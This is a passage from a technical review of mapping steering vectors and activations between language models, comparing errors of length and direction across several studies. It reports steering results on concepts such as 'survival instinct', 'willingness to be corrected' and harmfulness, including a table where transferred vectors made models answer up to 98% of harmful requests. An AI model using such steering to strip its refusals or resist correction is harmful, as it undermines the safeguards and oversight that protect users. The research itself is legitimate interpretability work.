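Bello and colleagues also predicted the large model's activations from a sparse autoencoder's feature weights for the small model. This worked slightly better than predicting them from the small model's activations, with a final loss of 5.44 instead of 5.94. Vectors mapped from single features were also better at making the large model write in capitals, mention dogs or switch to French. Bello and colleagues report that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mostly used a nonlinear autoencoder. That work also fitted its maps on the same data as its steering vectors, so the nonlinearity isn't the only difference between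 the two studies.

### What the offset adds to a displacement

Bello and colleagues kept the regression's offset $p$ when they mapped a steering vector $v$. For a least-squares fit $p=\bar y-A\bar x$, so the result is

$$Av+p=\bar y+A(v-\bar x).$$

The mapped vector therefore includes the target's average activation.

The harm this does depends on the length of $p$ relative to $Av$. Suppose the two are perpendicular and their sum is scaled to length one. If $p$ is a third as long as $Av$, the sum points 18 degrees away from $Av$, and its component in the intended direction is 95% of what it would be without $p$. If they are equally long, the angle is 45 degrees and 71% remains. If $p$ is three times as long, the angle is 72 degrees and 32% remains.

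When the offset $p$ is included, norm shrinkage also changes the direction of the predicted vector. If $Av$ should have length 12 and the offset has length 4 and is perpendicular to it, the angle between their sum and $Av$ is 18 degrees. If the regression shortens $Av$ to 4, that angle grows to 45 degrees, and dividing by the total length doesn't correct it. With $A$ alone, the shortened vector would keep its direction, and dividing by its length would completely remove the effect of the shrinkage. The error grows as the fit gets worse, because $A$ approaches zero while $p$ approaches the whole average activation.

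The transferred vectors worked anyway, perhaps because the offset pointed mostly along the existing states and so would lengthen them without changing their direction much. An experimenter can test whether the offset matters by mapping both $v$ and $-v$ and checking whether the results are opposite. If they aren't, the offset matters. Half the difference between the two results is exactly $Av$.

### Vectors added at their predicted length

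Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, mapped steering vectors between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a least-squares matrix and no offset. For seven of their eleven concepts they used a coefficient of 1 throughout, so they added the mapped vectors at the length the regression gave them. These vectors worked about as well as the target models' own. For example, Llama 2 put 33.9% of its probability on answers showing "survival instinct" without steering, 60.0% with its own vector, and 60.0% with the vectors mapped from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1.

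This looks like evidence against length loss, but the fitting data probably explains it. Huang and colleagues fitted each matrix $T$ on the same contrasting texts that defined the steering vector. There were at most 1,000 pairs per concept, or 2,000 activations, while the source activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, least squares can generally reproduce every target exactly, and a perfect fit loses no length. The steering vector is itself a weighted sum of the source activations in the fit, $v=\sum_i c_i x_i$, so

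$$Tv=\sum_i c_i\,Tx_i=\sum_i c_i\,y_i ,$$

which is the target model's own steering vector. Small differences remain for some concepts, perhaps from rounding in the pseudo-inverse, but such a transfer reveals little about how well a map predicts anything new.

Their second experiment is a real test because they fitted the matrix on texts for a different concept. Llama 2's own vector raised the score for willingness to be corrected from 63.8% to 91.2%. At a coefficient of 1, the vector predicted from Qwen2 raised it to 73.6% and the one from Llama 3.1 to 84.0%, which are 36% and 74% of the rise from Llama 2's own vector. Either lost length or a wrong direction could explain the smaller rises.

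The results for harmfulness separate the two better, since Huang and colleagues chose each coefficient for that concept by hand. Each percentage is the share of harmful answers to 50 requests:

| Source → target | Coefficient, map fitted on harmfulness | Harmful answers | Coefficient, map fitted on another concept | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 8 | 96% | 6.5 | 94% |
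| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 1.5 | 96% | 1.5 | 36% |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 4 | 90% | 20 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 1.5 | 88% | 3.5 | 32% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4 | 96% | 4 | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 8 | 98% | 8 | 64% |

The average falls from 94% to 51%. Both transfers into Qwen2 needed a larger coefficient with the unrelated map, as expected if that map shortened the vectors. The coefficient for the transfer from Llama 2 increased fivefold, but the harmful share still fell from 90% to 42%. Unless hand tuning missed a much better coefficient, the rest of that loss comes from error in the vector's direction.

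For the maps fitted on harmfulness, the coefficient depends on the source model. It is 4 for vectors from Llama 2, 8 for those from Qwen2 and 1.5 for those from Llama 3.1, the same values these vectors needed in their source models. This is probably because the vectors were principal components, which normally have length one in the source model. The map converts them into the target's units, so the coefficient only has to make up for the source's scale. The coefficients include no extra factor for shrinkage, which is consistent with these maps having reproduced their training data exactly.

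Their random-matrix control tests the effect of a vector's length as much as its direction. With the random matrix, the probability of the concept's answer moved to around 50% in most cases, as if the model were guessing. But the size they report for random matrices is consistent with entries that have a variance of 1, and such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer. Adding a vector that long at a coefficient of 1 could break the model regardless of the vector's direction.

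Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also added mapped vectors without matching their length. They used no activations to fit their maps. Instead, they used least squares to map each token's output row in one model to the same token's output row in another model of the same family. Adding a token's output row to the final state raises that token's score, and a vector added at an earlier layer reaches the final state through the skip connections. A steering vector that works by promoting certain words should therefore promote the same words after mapping.

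They transferred vectors for seven behaviours between Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a toxicity vector between four sizes of GPT-2. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. A test that doesn't depend on length also indicated that the direction was preserved. After mapping from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model, the vector for short-sighted choices was still closest to words such as "simpler" and "immediate".

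Lee and colleagues used a coefficient of 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest. Similar results at these settings suggest that the predicted lengths were roughly right, but a fit on output rows can't guarantee that, because its R² measures only how well the map predicts other output rows. Steering vectors may have most of their length in directions where those rows hardly vary.

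### Vectors from edited descriptions

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues predict an activation from a description in words. Initial training on summaries written by another model gives an R² of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. If the length rule held, the predicted deviations would then be 77% to 89% as long as the real ones. This loss of length doesn't matter for steering here, because the researchers rescaled the difference between two reconstructions to a chosen fraction of the current activation's length.

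The researchers' main test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits, carrots and the word "habit". They edited the description to mention mice, cheese and "house" instead, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the rescaled difference at the line break only.

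When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. An addition that large turns the activation by 27 degrees or more if the two are perpendicular. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half, and at every strength fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word. Some completions were odd, such as one that added a remark about its own humour.

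They offer three possible explanations: the plan to rhyme may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be inaccurate. None of these involves the vector's length, and the sweep over strengths makes a length problem unlikely. Some evidence supports the layer explanation. They trained an autoencoder on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction consistently produced "mouse". The same replacement did nothing in Opus 4.6, though the two models differ in more than the layer. A change at one token might also not be enough, because the prompt still contains "carrot" and still calls for a rhyme with "grab it".

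The R² of 0.6 to 0.8 is little help in judging the third explanation, because it measures how well the reconstructor predicts whole activations across a large collection of text, while steering depends on the difference between the reconstructions from two nearly identical descriptions. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel, so the difference could be more accurate than the R² suggests. But if the edit changes the reconstruction only slightly, the difference could be mostly error.

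Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited description contained the word the researchers hoped to see. A second experiment avoids this. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in those instructions. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions, which should reduce the error in its direction.

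Adding this vector raised the share of odd answers more effectively than adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number. However, how often Opus 4.6 gives an even number without steering is sensitive to the size of the reward in the prompt and to details of how the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

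## Evidence from predicted vectors used in place of activations

The main methods that replace an activation or input embedding with a predicted vector all set its length to a value in the language model's usual range, so their failures come mostly from errors in the vector's direction.

### Proteins and molecules in a prompt slot

Golkar and colleagues put a placeholder token in a prompt, for example after "Tell me about the protein", and write information from a specialist network into that token's state. Their method, the Latent Interconnect Protocol, connects three protein networks and three molecule networks to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. All the networks stay frozen.

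Each layer's ridge map predicts the language model's state at the object's name after a prompt that describes the object. It computes $\delta=Wz+b$ from the specialist's standardised embedding $z$. The mixing rule given earlier then turns the token's state $h$ towards $\delta$ by an amount that depends on the weight $\alpha$, without changing the length of $h$. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $h$, the state turns by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan\theta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so $\theta$ is 6 degrees at $\alpha=0.1$, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 84 degrees at 0.9. Golkar and colleagues apply this rule at six layers. They start each $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9, with higher values at layers where using the ridge map alone gave better answers to questions. Training then adjusts the weights.

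Since the length of $\delta$ has no effect, the maps need no calibration to the units of six specialists, the scales of three language models or the growth of the norm between writes. Vectors from separately fitted maps can also share a prompt without the longer ones dominating.

However, the rule does not remove the shrinkage inside $\delta$. The map predicts whole activations, so $b$ supplies the average state at an object's name, and a poor fit or a strong penalty leaves $\delta$ pointing mostly along that average. In the earlier example with an R² of 0.09, the prediction is 22 degrees from the average instead of 53, and changing its length does not change that angle. Scaling up $W$ but not $b$ would widen it.

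Task training can do exactly that, because it adjusts $W$ and $b$ separately. Over 2,000 steps, it changes the maps, offsets and mixing weights to make correct answers more likely. Golkar and colleagues then asked yes/no questions about proteins and molecules they had kept out of the fitting, and scored the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. With Kimi K2.6, these were the ranges across the three specialists in each domain:

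| Questions | AUROC after task training |
|---|---|
| Proteins, kinds of question used in training | 0.92–0.93 |
| Molecules, kinds of question used in training | 0.87–0.93 |
| Molecules, withheld: is the mass above 329 daltons? | 0.89–0.93 |
| Molecules, withheld: is it a drug? | 0.65–0.72 |
| Molecules, withheld: is it a metabolite? | 0.45–0.57 |

The ridge maps already supported predictions on a range of questions before this training. For proteins, training raised scores in all three language models, both on kinds of question used in training and on kinds withheld from it. For molecules, it generally raised scores on the kinds used in training but lowered them on most of the withheld kinds, and scores on the mass question improved only in Kimi K2.6. Enlarging every deviation by the same factor would be unlikely to raise scores for some properties and lower them for others, so training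 must also have changed the directions of the deviations.

In a test with Kimi K2.6, ridge maps fitted to the state at a protein's name led to better answers than those fitted to the average state over its description. Golkar and colleagues judged both kinds of map by the language model's answers about 200 held-out proteins, which avoids comparing R² values computed for different targets.

The ablations vary the layer, the number of tokens, the size of the specialist and the form of the map, but neither the main text nor the appendix tests another rule for the length, so it is unknown how much preserving the norm contributes. In an ablation on Gemma 3 12B, writing to one token at six layers worked better than writing at the best single layer, which worked better than writing at the input. Repeated writes should counteract the dilution of a replaced state by later layers, but each of the six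 maps also predicts a different layer's state, so the extra writes may have helped by adding information.

The direction of a predicted vector carries more than the object's identity. When different proteins shared a database name, the language models could still use the predicted vectors to distinguish them by lineage and protein length better than chance. Some information is lost or unused, however. A larger, nonlinear version of the connection reached an AUROC of 0.88 on withheld protein questions in Kimi K2.6, while simple classifiers trained with labels for those questions reached 0.96 using only the specialist's embeddings.

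### Final-layer states as the next input

Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS system uses predicted vectors much more heavily. Four copies of one language model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three write no text. Each feeds its final-layer state back in as its next input, up to 80 times, and passes its stored attention keys and values to the next agent. The solver then writes the answer.

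The matrix $W_a$ maps a final state to an input. It is the least-squares map described earlier, from tokens' output rows to their input rows, with a small ridge penalty added.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS is about four times as fast as a system whose agents exchange text, and 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate on average. They credit the map with gains of 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks.

Regression shortens the predicted vectors, but final-layer states are far longer than input embeddings (about 140 times as long in Qwen3 4B, according to Peng and colleagues), which creates a length error in the opposite direction. In their appendix, Zou and colleagues divide the map by the ratio of the two lengths, which corrects the difference in scale but not the shrinkage. The version that Yang and colleagues tested in *LatentLens* corrects both errors by rescaling every mapped vector to the average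 length of an input embedding.

### What a relative error of 0.919 implies

Tied models use one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, so $W_a$ is practically the identity, and Yang and colleagues measured errors below one part in a million. In the untied models they measured, which have two separate matrices, a token's input and output rows are almost perpendicular on average, so the relative error $\|W_{\text{out}}W_a-W_{\text{in}}\|_F/\|W_{\text{in}}\|_F$ is close to 1.

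The map has no offset, so the length identity applies to whole vectors instead of deviations. With a penalty as small as the $10^{-5}$ used here, the fit is close to plain least squares, and the predicted rows keep a share $1-0.919^2=0.155$ of the squared length of the real ones. Their typical length is the square root of that, 39%. The same number is the pooled cosine between predicted and real rows:

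| Untied model | Relative error | Share of squared length | Length kept | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 0.919 | 15.5% | 39% | 67° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 12.0% | 35% | 70° |

The regression would give a share of about 3% even if the rows were unrelated, because it has about 4,000 source dimensions and only about 150,000 tokens to fit. The two matrices are therefore related, but only weakly.

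Multiplying the predicted rows by about 2.5 makes them as long as the embeddings but leaves them 67 degrees off in direction. By the formula for stretched predictions, this raises their squared error from 0.84 to about 1.21 times the squared length of the embeddings, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting all zeros. These figures describe vocabulary rows, not the final-layer states that LatentMAS sends through the map.

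### A control with the same prompts

A system of four agents differs from a single model in more than its latent vectors. The solver also has access to the earlier agents' prompts, which break the task into roles. Yang and colleagues therefore built a control that keeps those prompts and leaves out the latent vectors. They compared average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and programming, with 20 latent vectors per agent:

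| Model | Single model | Control | LatentMAS | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (tied) | 77.06% | 79.16% | 72.92% | −6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B (untied) | 79.14% | 81.64% | 64.20% | −17.4 points |
| Qwen3 14B (untied) | 82.22% | 84.35% | 56.92% | −27.4 points |

The prompts alone improved on the single model, and adding the latent vectors lowered accuracy in every case. Most of the loss in the 8B model came from two programming benchmarks, where accuracy fell from 74% to 26% and from 82% to 30%. On the first, the number of answers that were not valid code rose from 35 to 207 out of 378, while the number of programs that ran and failed hardly changed. Accuracy on the other five benchmarks fell by an average of 4.5 points. The 14B model lost accuracy on all seven.

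These results contradict the original ones. Zou and colleagues report 74.6% for LatentMAS on the first programming benchmark with the same 8B model. They tuned their settings and tried several numbers of latent vectors, including zero, while Yang and colleagues fixed the number at 20 for this comparison. Yang and colleagues got 73.3% on that benchmark when they used a single latent vector per agent. Zou and colleagues also cut off answers to medical questions at 4,096 tokens, half the later limit, and their single 8B model scored 53% on those questions, compared with 75% in the later test. A tight limit penalises a model that reasons at length in text and favours a system that writes less.

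The number of latent vectors affected the three models differently:

| Latent vectors per agent | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 81.2% | – |
| 10 | 74.3% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 72.9% | 64.2% | 56.9% |
| 40 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 28.2% |
| 80 | 64.3% | 63.5% | 7.2% |

The 8B and 14B models have the same relative error and use the same rule for length, yet one levels off near 64% and the other nearly stops working. How well the map fits the vocabulary therefore doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. The 4B model's map fits the vocabulary perfectly, and its accuracy still falls by 15 points. One likely reason is that repeated feedback gives the model inputs that did not occur in training.

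### Zeros, noise and the missing map

Yang and colleagues next changed the vectors that the two smaller models received. In the noise conditions, they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, either before the map or after it. The shuffle conditions kept a vector's values and permuted its coordinates. Average accuracies with 20 latent vectors per agent were:

| Vectors fed in | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
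|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| Mapped states | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| States without the map, rescaled | 73.69% | 81.47% |
| Zeros | 78.93% | 82.59% |
| Noise sent through the map | 42.44% | 76.54% |
| Noise fed in directly | 43.18% | 81.43% |
| Shuffled states sent through the map | 46.49% | 77.50% |
| Mapped states, then shuffled | 45.39% | 81.98% |

Every vector except the zeros was scaled to the average length of an input embedding. The rows for those vectors still differ, so the differences come from direction.

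In the 8B model, removing the map recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Zeros and direct noise worked equally well, so this recovery doesn't show that the unmapped states communicated anything. It is more likely that this model is insensitive to most wrong directions but sensitive to the ones the map produces. Even random vectors became somewhat harmful after passing through the map. The mapped vectors may resemble real embeddings just enough that the model treats them like garbled text, though no experiment has tested this.

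Squared error would have ranked these inputs wrongly. If the correct input is a real token's embedding, the squared error is about 2 for direct noise, about 1.21 for the rescaled map and exactly 1 for zeros. Measured accuracy was 81% with direct noise, 64% with the rescaled map and 83% with zeros, so the rescaled map did by far the most damage even though its squared error was lower than that of direct noise.

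In the 4B model, by contrast, zeros were harmless, but noise at full length cut accuracy almost in half. On two sets of four-choice science questions, the noise reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing. The length of a wrong vector therefore matters a great deal for this model. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that later latent vectors carry less and less information about the question, while rescaling keeps each of them as long as a real embedding, so they come to act like noise. Testing shorter vectors would help settle this, although normalization would keep a moderate shortening from affecting the first attention sublayer.

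Some supporting evidence comes from classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained to recognise a question's field from the vectors. For the 8B model's planner, the classifier scored 91 out of 100 on the first mapped vector, about the same as on the first state from a system that exchanges text. With 20 mapped vectors the score fell to 52, compared with 95 for 20 states from the text system. The score of 91 also fits their warning that a classifier may recover information the language model cannot use. Multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix preserves everything a newly trained linear classifier needs, even if it turns every vector in a direction that did not occur in the model's training.

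### A rotation instead of a ridge map

*StateBridge*, by Peng and colleagues, has the sending agent write its message as text, then transmits vectors instead of the words. It takes the final-layer states of the last 64 tokens of the message as the rows of a matrix $S$, and the input embeddings of the same tokens as the rows of $R$. It centres both sets and whitens them, rescaling each so that it varies equally in all the directions it occupies. An orthogonal Procrustes fit then aligns the whitened states with the whitened embeddings. It then restores the mean and spread of $R$, rescales each vector to the average embedding length and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

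Peng and colleagues argue against ridge regression with a formula for what it would send:

$$S_{\text{ridge}}=H R,\qquad H=(SS^\top+\gamma I)^{-1}SS^\top .$$

Every vector the receiver gets is a weighted mixture of the 64 token embeddings, whatever the penalty $\gamma$. With almost no penalty, $H$ approaches the identity, so the receiver gets nearly the original embeddings of the text. With a very strong penalty, the vectors shrink towards zero rather than towards the average embedding, because this version of the regression is not centred.

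The ablations, on five benchmarks with Qwen3 4B, seem to bear the argument out:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.4% |
| Ridge regression instead of the rotation | 74.9% |
| Without rescaling to embedding length | 79.5% |
| Without the move towards the vocabulary | 80.2% |
| Random noise | 48.8% |

The ridge version kept the rescaling step, so a uniform loss of length cannot explain its 7.5-point deficit. Nearly all of the deficit comes from the two programming benchmarks, where scores fell by 14 and 19 points. Scores on the other three fell by 1.4 points on average. The damage from noise is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found in the same model.

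But the rotation has the same limit as the ridge map. Three points in a plane, once centred and whitened, always form an equilateral triangle of a fixed size, and a rotation or reflection can carry any such triangle onto any other. The same holds for 64 points in a space of thousands of dimensions. If no token embedding is redundant and the regularization is negligible,

$$S_wS_w^\top=R_wR_w^\top=64\,I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top ,$$

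where $S_w$ and $R_w$ are the whitened sets and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Some rotation or reflection then carries $S_w$ exactly onto $R_w$, and undoing the whitening gives back $R$, the embeddings of the text. Peng and colleagues prove that the rotation preserves distances between whitened states, but the whitening has already made all those distances equal.

The method adds a regularization constant of 0.001, and messages repeat tokens, so a little of the original states can survive, though the published formulas imply it should be very little. The deficit of the ridge version is therefore puzzling, because a weakly penalised ridge map would send nearly the same vectors. Either the penalty was strong enough to distort them or the code differs from the formulas. Peng and colleagues also say that the 140-fold difference in length persists after the alignment, although restoring the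 spread of $R$ should already have removed it. Omitting the rescaling loses only 2.9 points, which fits a small error in length better than a 140-fold one.

As evidence that more than text is transmitted, they cite a medical case in which the critic recovered parts of the planner's message that were outside the transmitted tokens, including "koilonychia", the technical term for the patient's flat nails. But the critic's usual prompt also contains the question, which describes the patient, so the model could have supplied the term itself. A stronger test would give the receiver the plain embeddings of the same 64 tokens and compare the results.

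StateBridge had the best or equal best score in 22 of 26 comparisons, and its average was 2.4 to 2.9 points above the best alternative on each of four models. The comparison scores for Qwen3 4B and 8B match Zou and colleagues' published scores to the decimal, so they probably come from that earlier paper. StateBridge could write up to 8,192 tokens on medical questions, twice the limit reported in the earlier paper, which may have contributed to its gains of 3 to 4 points. Its 6.6-point advantage on one set of competition problems amounts to two problems out of 30.

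The results for OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 32B do not rely on borrowed scores. In OLMo 3, agents exchanging text averaged 73.9%, LatentMAS 55.1%, and StateBridge 76.7%. Peng and colleagues attribute LatentMAS's failure to differences in layer structure, but all the agents in a run share the same weights, so their layers cannot differ. Harmful directions from the map between final states and input embeddings are a likelier cause, given what happened in Qwen3 8B when Yang and colleagues removed the map.

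## Telling an error of length from an error of direction

A predicted vector that steers weakly may be too short or may point the wrong way. It may also be added at a point in the model where even the true vector would have little effect. Restoring the true length and the true direction separately can distinguish these causes.

### Crossing direction with length

Let $\delta$ be a displacement measured in the target model and $\hat\delta$ the map's prediction of it. The test adds each of these four vectors in turn, with the same steering coefficient:

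$$\delta,\qquad \|\hat\delta\|\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|},\qquad \|\delta\|\,\frac{\hat\delta}{\|\hat\delta\|},\qquad \hat\delta .$$

The four combinations of length and direction are the true displacement, the true direction at the predicted length, the predicted direction at the true length, and the unaltered prediction. To test replacement, the experimenter forms the same four combinations for the deviation from the average activation and adds that average back to each.

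| True displacement | True direction, predicted length | Predicted direction, true length | Unaltered prediction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Length |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Direction |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Both |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | Two small errors that add up |
| Fails | – | – | Fails | The place or the method of writing |

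Rescaling is enough in the first and fourth rows. Steering effects vary in degree, so it helps to express each result as a fraction of the effect of $\delta$.

In this invented example, a behaviour score rises by 0.2 for every unit added along the true displacement and responds to nothing else. The true displacement has length 10. Map A predicts a vector of length 3 at 26 degrees to the true displacement (a cosine of 0.9), and map B predicts one of length 9 at 73 degrees (a cosine of 0.3).

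| Vector added | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| True displacement | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| True direction, predicted length | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Predicted direction, true length | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Unaltered prediction | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Both unaltered predictions produce 27% of the full effect. Rescaled to the true length, map A's prediction produces 90% and map B's only 30%. A coefficient of 3.7 would give map B the full effect too, but it would also add about 32 units at right angles to the true displacement, which would probably affect a real model's output.

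The test requires $\delta$, so it can validate a map only on concepts whose vectors the experimenter can measure in the target model. Sadeghi and Becker had those vectors but compared only their directions, so their results don't show how much using the predicted length would have hurt performance.

### Controls

The real activation, or the target model's own steering vector, is the ceiling. If it has no effect, the other three results can't show whether the error is in length or direction.

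When a predicted vector replaces an activation, using the average activation instead shows what a map with an R² of 0 would achieve. A prediction that does no better than the average contributes nothing specific to its source. When the vector is added to an activation, this control matters mainly if the vector contains some of the average, as it does when the regression's offset is left in a mapped displacement.

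Adding a random vector of equal norm shows how much effect a disturbance of that size has regardless of direction. If a random vector of length 10 raised the invented score by 0.5, most of map B's 0.60 would be a general effect of disturbing the model. When Galeone and colleagues changed a model's JSON formatting, they used as controls 100 random directions at matched norm and 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and none of the 110 had any effect. Results from one model may not carry over to another, since noise as long as a normal embedding was harmless in one of the LatentMAS models and ruinous in another.

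### Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, ran a version of the crossed test on whole activations. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence over two million tokens. The reconstructions are shorter than the originals, so he also tested reconstructions rescaled to the original length and originals rescaled to the reconstruction's length.

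Rescaling the original vector to the reconstruction's length gave a KL of almost zero. When the reconstruction was instead rescaled to the original's length, the KL was slightly higher than for the unaltered reconstruction. Gurnee attributes this increase to the larger squared error, which fits the earlier result that stretching an unbiased prediction moves it further from its target.

Gurnee concludes that shrinkage does not cause the damage, but his test supports a narrower claim. GPT-2 normalizes the input to each sublayer, so shortening a whole activation should change little. An autoencoder's penalty shrinks the features but not the offset, which changes the direction of their sum. In the running example, where the average has length 60, shrinking the deviation from 80 to 64 reduces the angle between the activation and the average from 53 to 47 degrees. Gurnee's correction restores the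 total length but leaves the angle at 47 degrees. Stretching only the deviation would test whether this kind of shrinkage matters.

For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the change in norm explained more of the damage. This is plausible because GPT-2 adds attention's output to the residual stream without normalizing it first.

Gurnee called the errors pathological because a reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random vector at the same distance from the original. He thought the random vectors might be a poor baseline, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. This changed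 the output about as much as the reconstruction errors did, although the match varied by layer. They got similar results when they used the difference between two real activations.

An equal-norm control should therefore have realistic covariance. Lee and Heimersheim also warn against moving from the current activation towards another one, because this partly subtracts the current activation, and that subtraction itself has a large effect. Judged against their baseline, the reconstruction errors are ordinary errors of direction, and correcting the norm doesn't remove them.

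### Equal distances, unequal damage

Squared error penalizes an error in length as much as an error in direction that moves the vector the same distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested whether the two kinds of error also affect a model equally. They moved every state in eight middle layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model by a fixed distance, either by rescaling it or by turning it in a random direction. For a state of length 20, a distance of 5 means a 25% change in length or a turn of about 14 degrees.

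At a distance of 1, turning the vectors raised prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling them raised it by 0.009, a 43-fold difference. The ratio fell to about 5 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20. But on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, rescaling by a distance of 5 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning by the same distance lowered it only to 87.9%. Measuring only prediction loss would have missed the harm from wrong lengths.

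In TinyLlama the result for loss reversed, and rescaling was about five times as damaging at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that its RMSNorm is the cause, but RMSNorm removes length from a sublayer's input just as LayerNorm does. Another possible cause is the fixed distance, because shortening a state by more than its own length reverses its direction. For example, shortening a state of length 15 by 20 multiplies it by −1/3. If TinyLlama's states are shorter than Pythia's, some of its apparent length errors could have been reversals of direction.

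### When the real activation fails too

A vector can steer a model well even when its length is far from any that occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being given correct examples of it. To build one, they found the attention heads whose outputs most helped the model do the task, averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts, and expressed the result as a residual-stream vector.

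The two tasks were turning present-tense verbs into past tense in Qwen2.5 7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt gave ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that "dog" might come with the Spanish for "cat". The goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the shuffling. Each shuffled prompt had a matching prompt with the correct answers, and the natural change was the difference between their final-token states at the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama.

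The function vectors that worked had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2, which are 77 and 26 times the natural change. In the table, 1 is the effect of inserting the correct prompt's final-token state at the chosen layer and again at every later layer:

| Intervention at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its effective length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
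| Exact state from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| *At the effective length:* | | |
| Direction of the natural change | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The exact state had almost no effect, so a perfect map would also have failed here. Someone who saw no steering from a prediction of that state might have blamed norm shrinkage, but restoring the natural length would not have helped.

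The setup suggests why. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8, but all the heads that supplied them are in later layers. The vectors therefore contained information that the model normally writes only after those blocks, so the natural change there could not include it. The shuffled examples also remained in the prompt, where later layers could still use them.

The effect depended on the vector staying in the residual stream. When the researchers subtracted it at a later layer, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. A vector that has to persist until those blocks, while the state around it grows, may need to be far longer than a natural change at the layer where it is added.

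In the controls at equal length, only the right task's vector worked in Llama, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well. Success in Qwen at 77 times the natural length is therefore weak evidence that the vector's direction was right for the task. The controls covered only one selected task and layer per model, which is too little to show how often this happens.

Natural length did work in another of their experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model recorded this bit, they added the average difference between activations for its two values, limited to 16 directions. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, versus about 2% for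 edits in random directions. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state did no better.

Natural length is therefore a sensible target when the real state has an effect on its own. If it has none, the experimenter needs to write at a different layer, write at several layers, or choose a length based on the behaviour and check the result against equal-norm controls.

### Three measures of fit

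R², cosine and norm ratio each leave something out. Let $r$ be the typical length of predicted deviations divided by that of real ones, and $c$ the cosine between them, pooled over all examples. Expanding the squared error gives

$$R^2 = 2rc-r^2 .$$

Three maps with quite different faults can therefore have the same R²:

| Norm ratio $r$ | Cosine $c$ | R² | Best factor $c/r$ | R² after rescaling |
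|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

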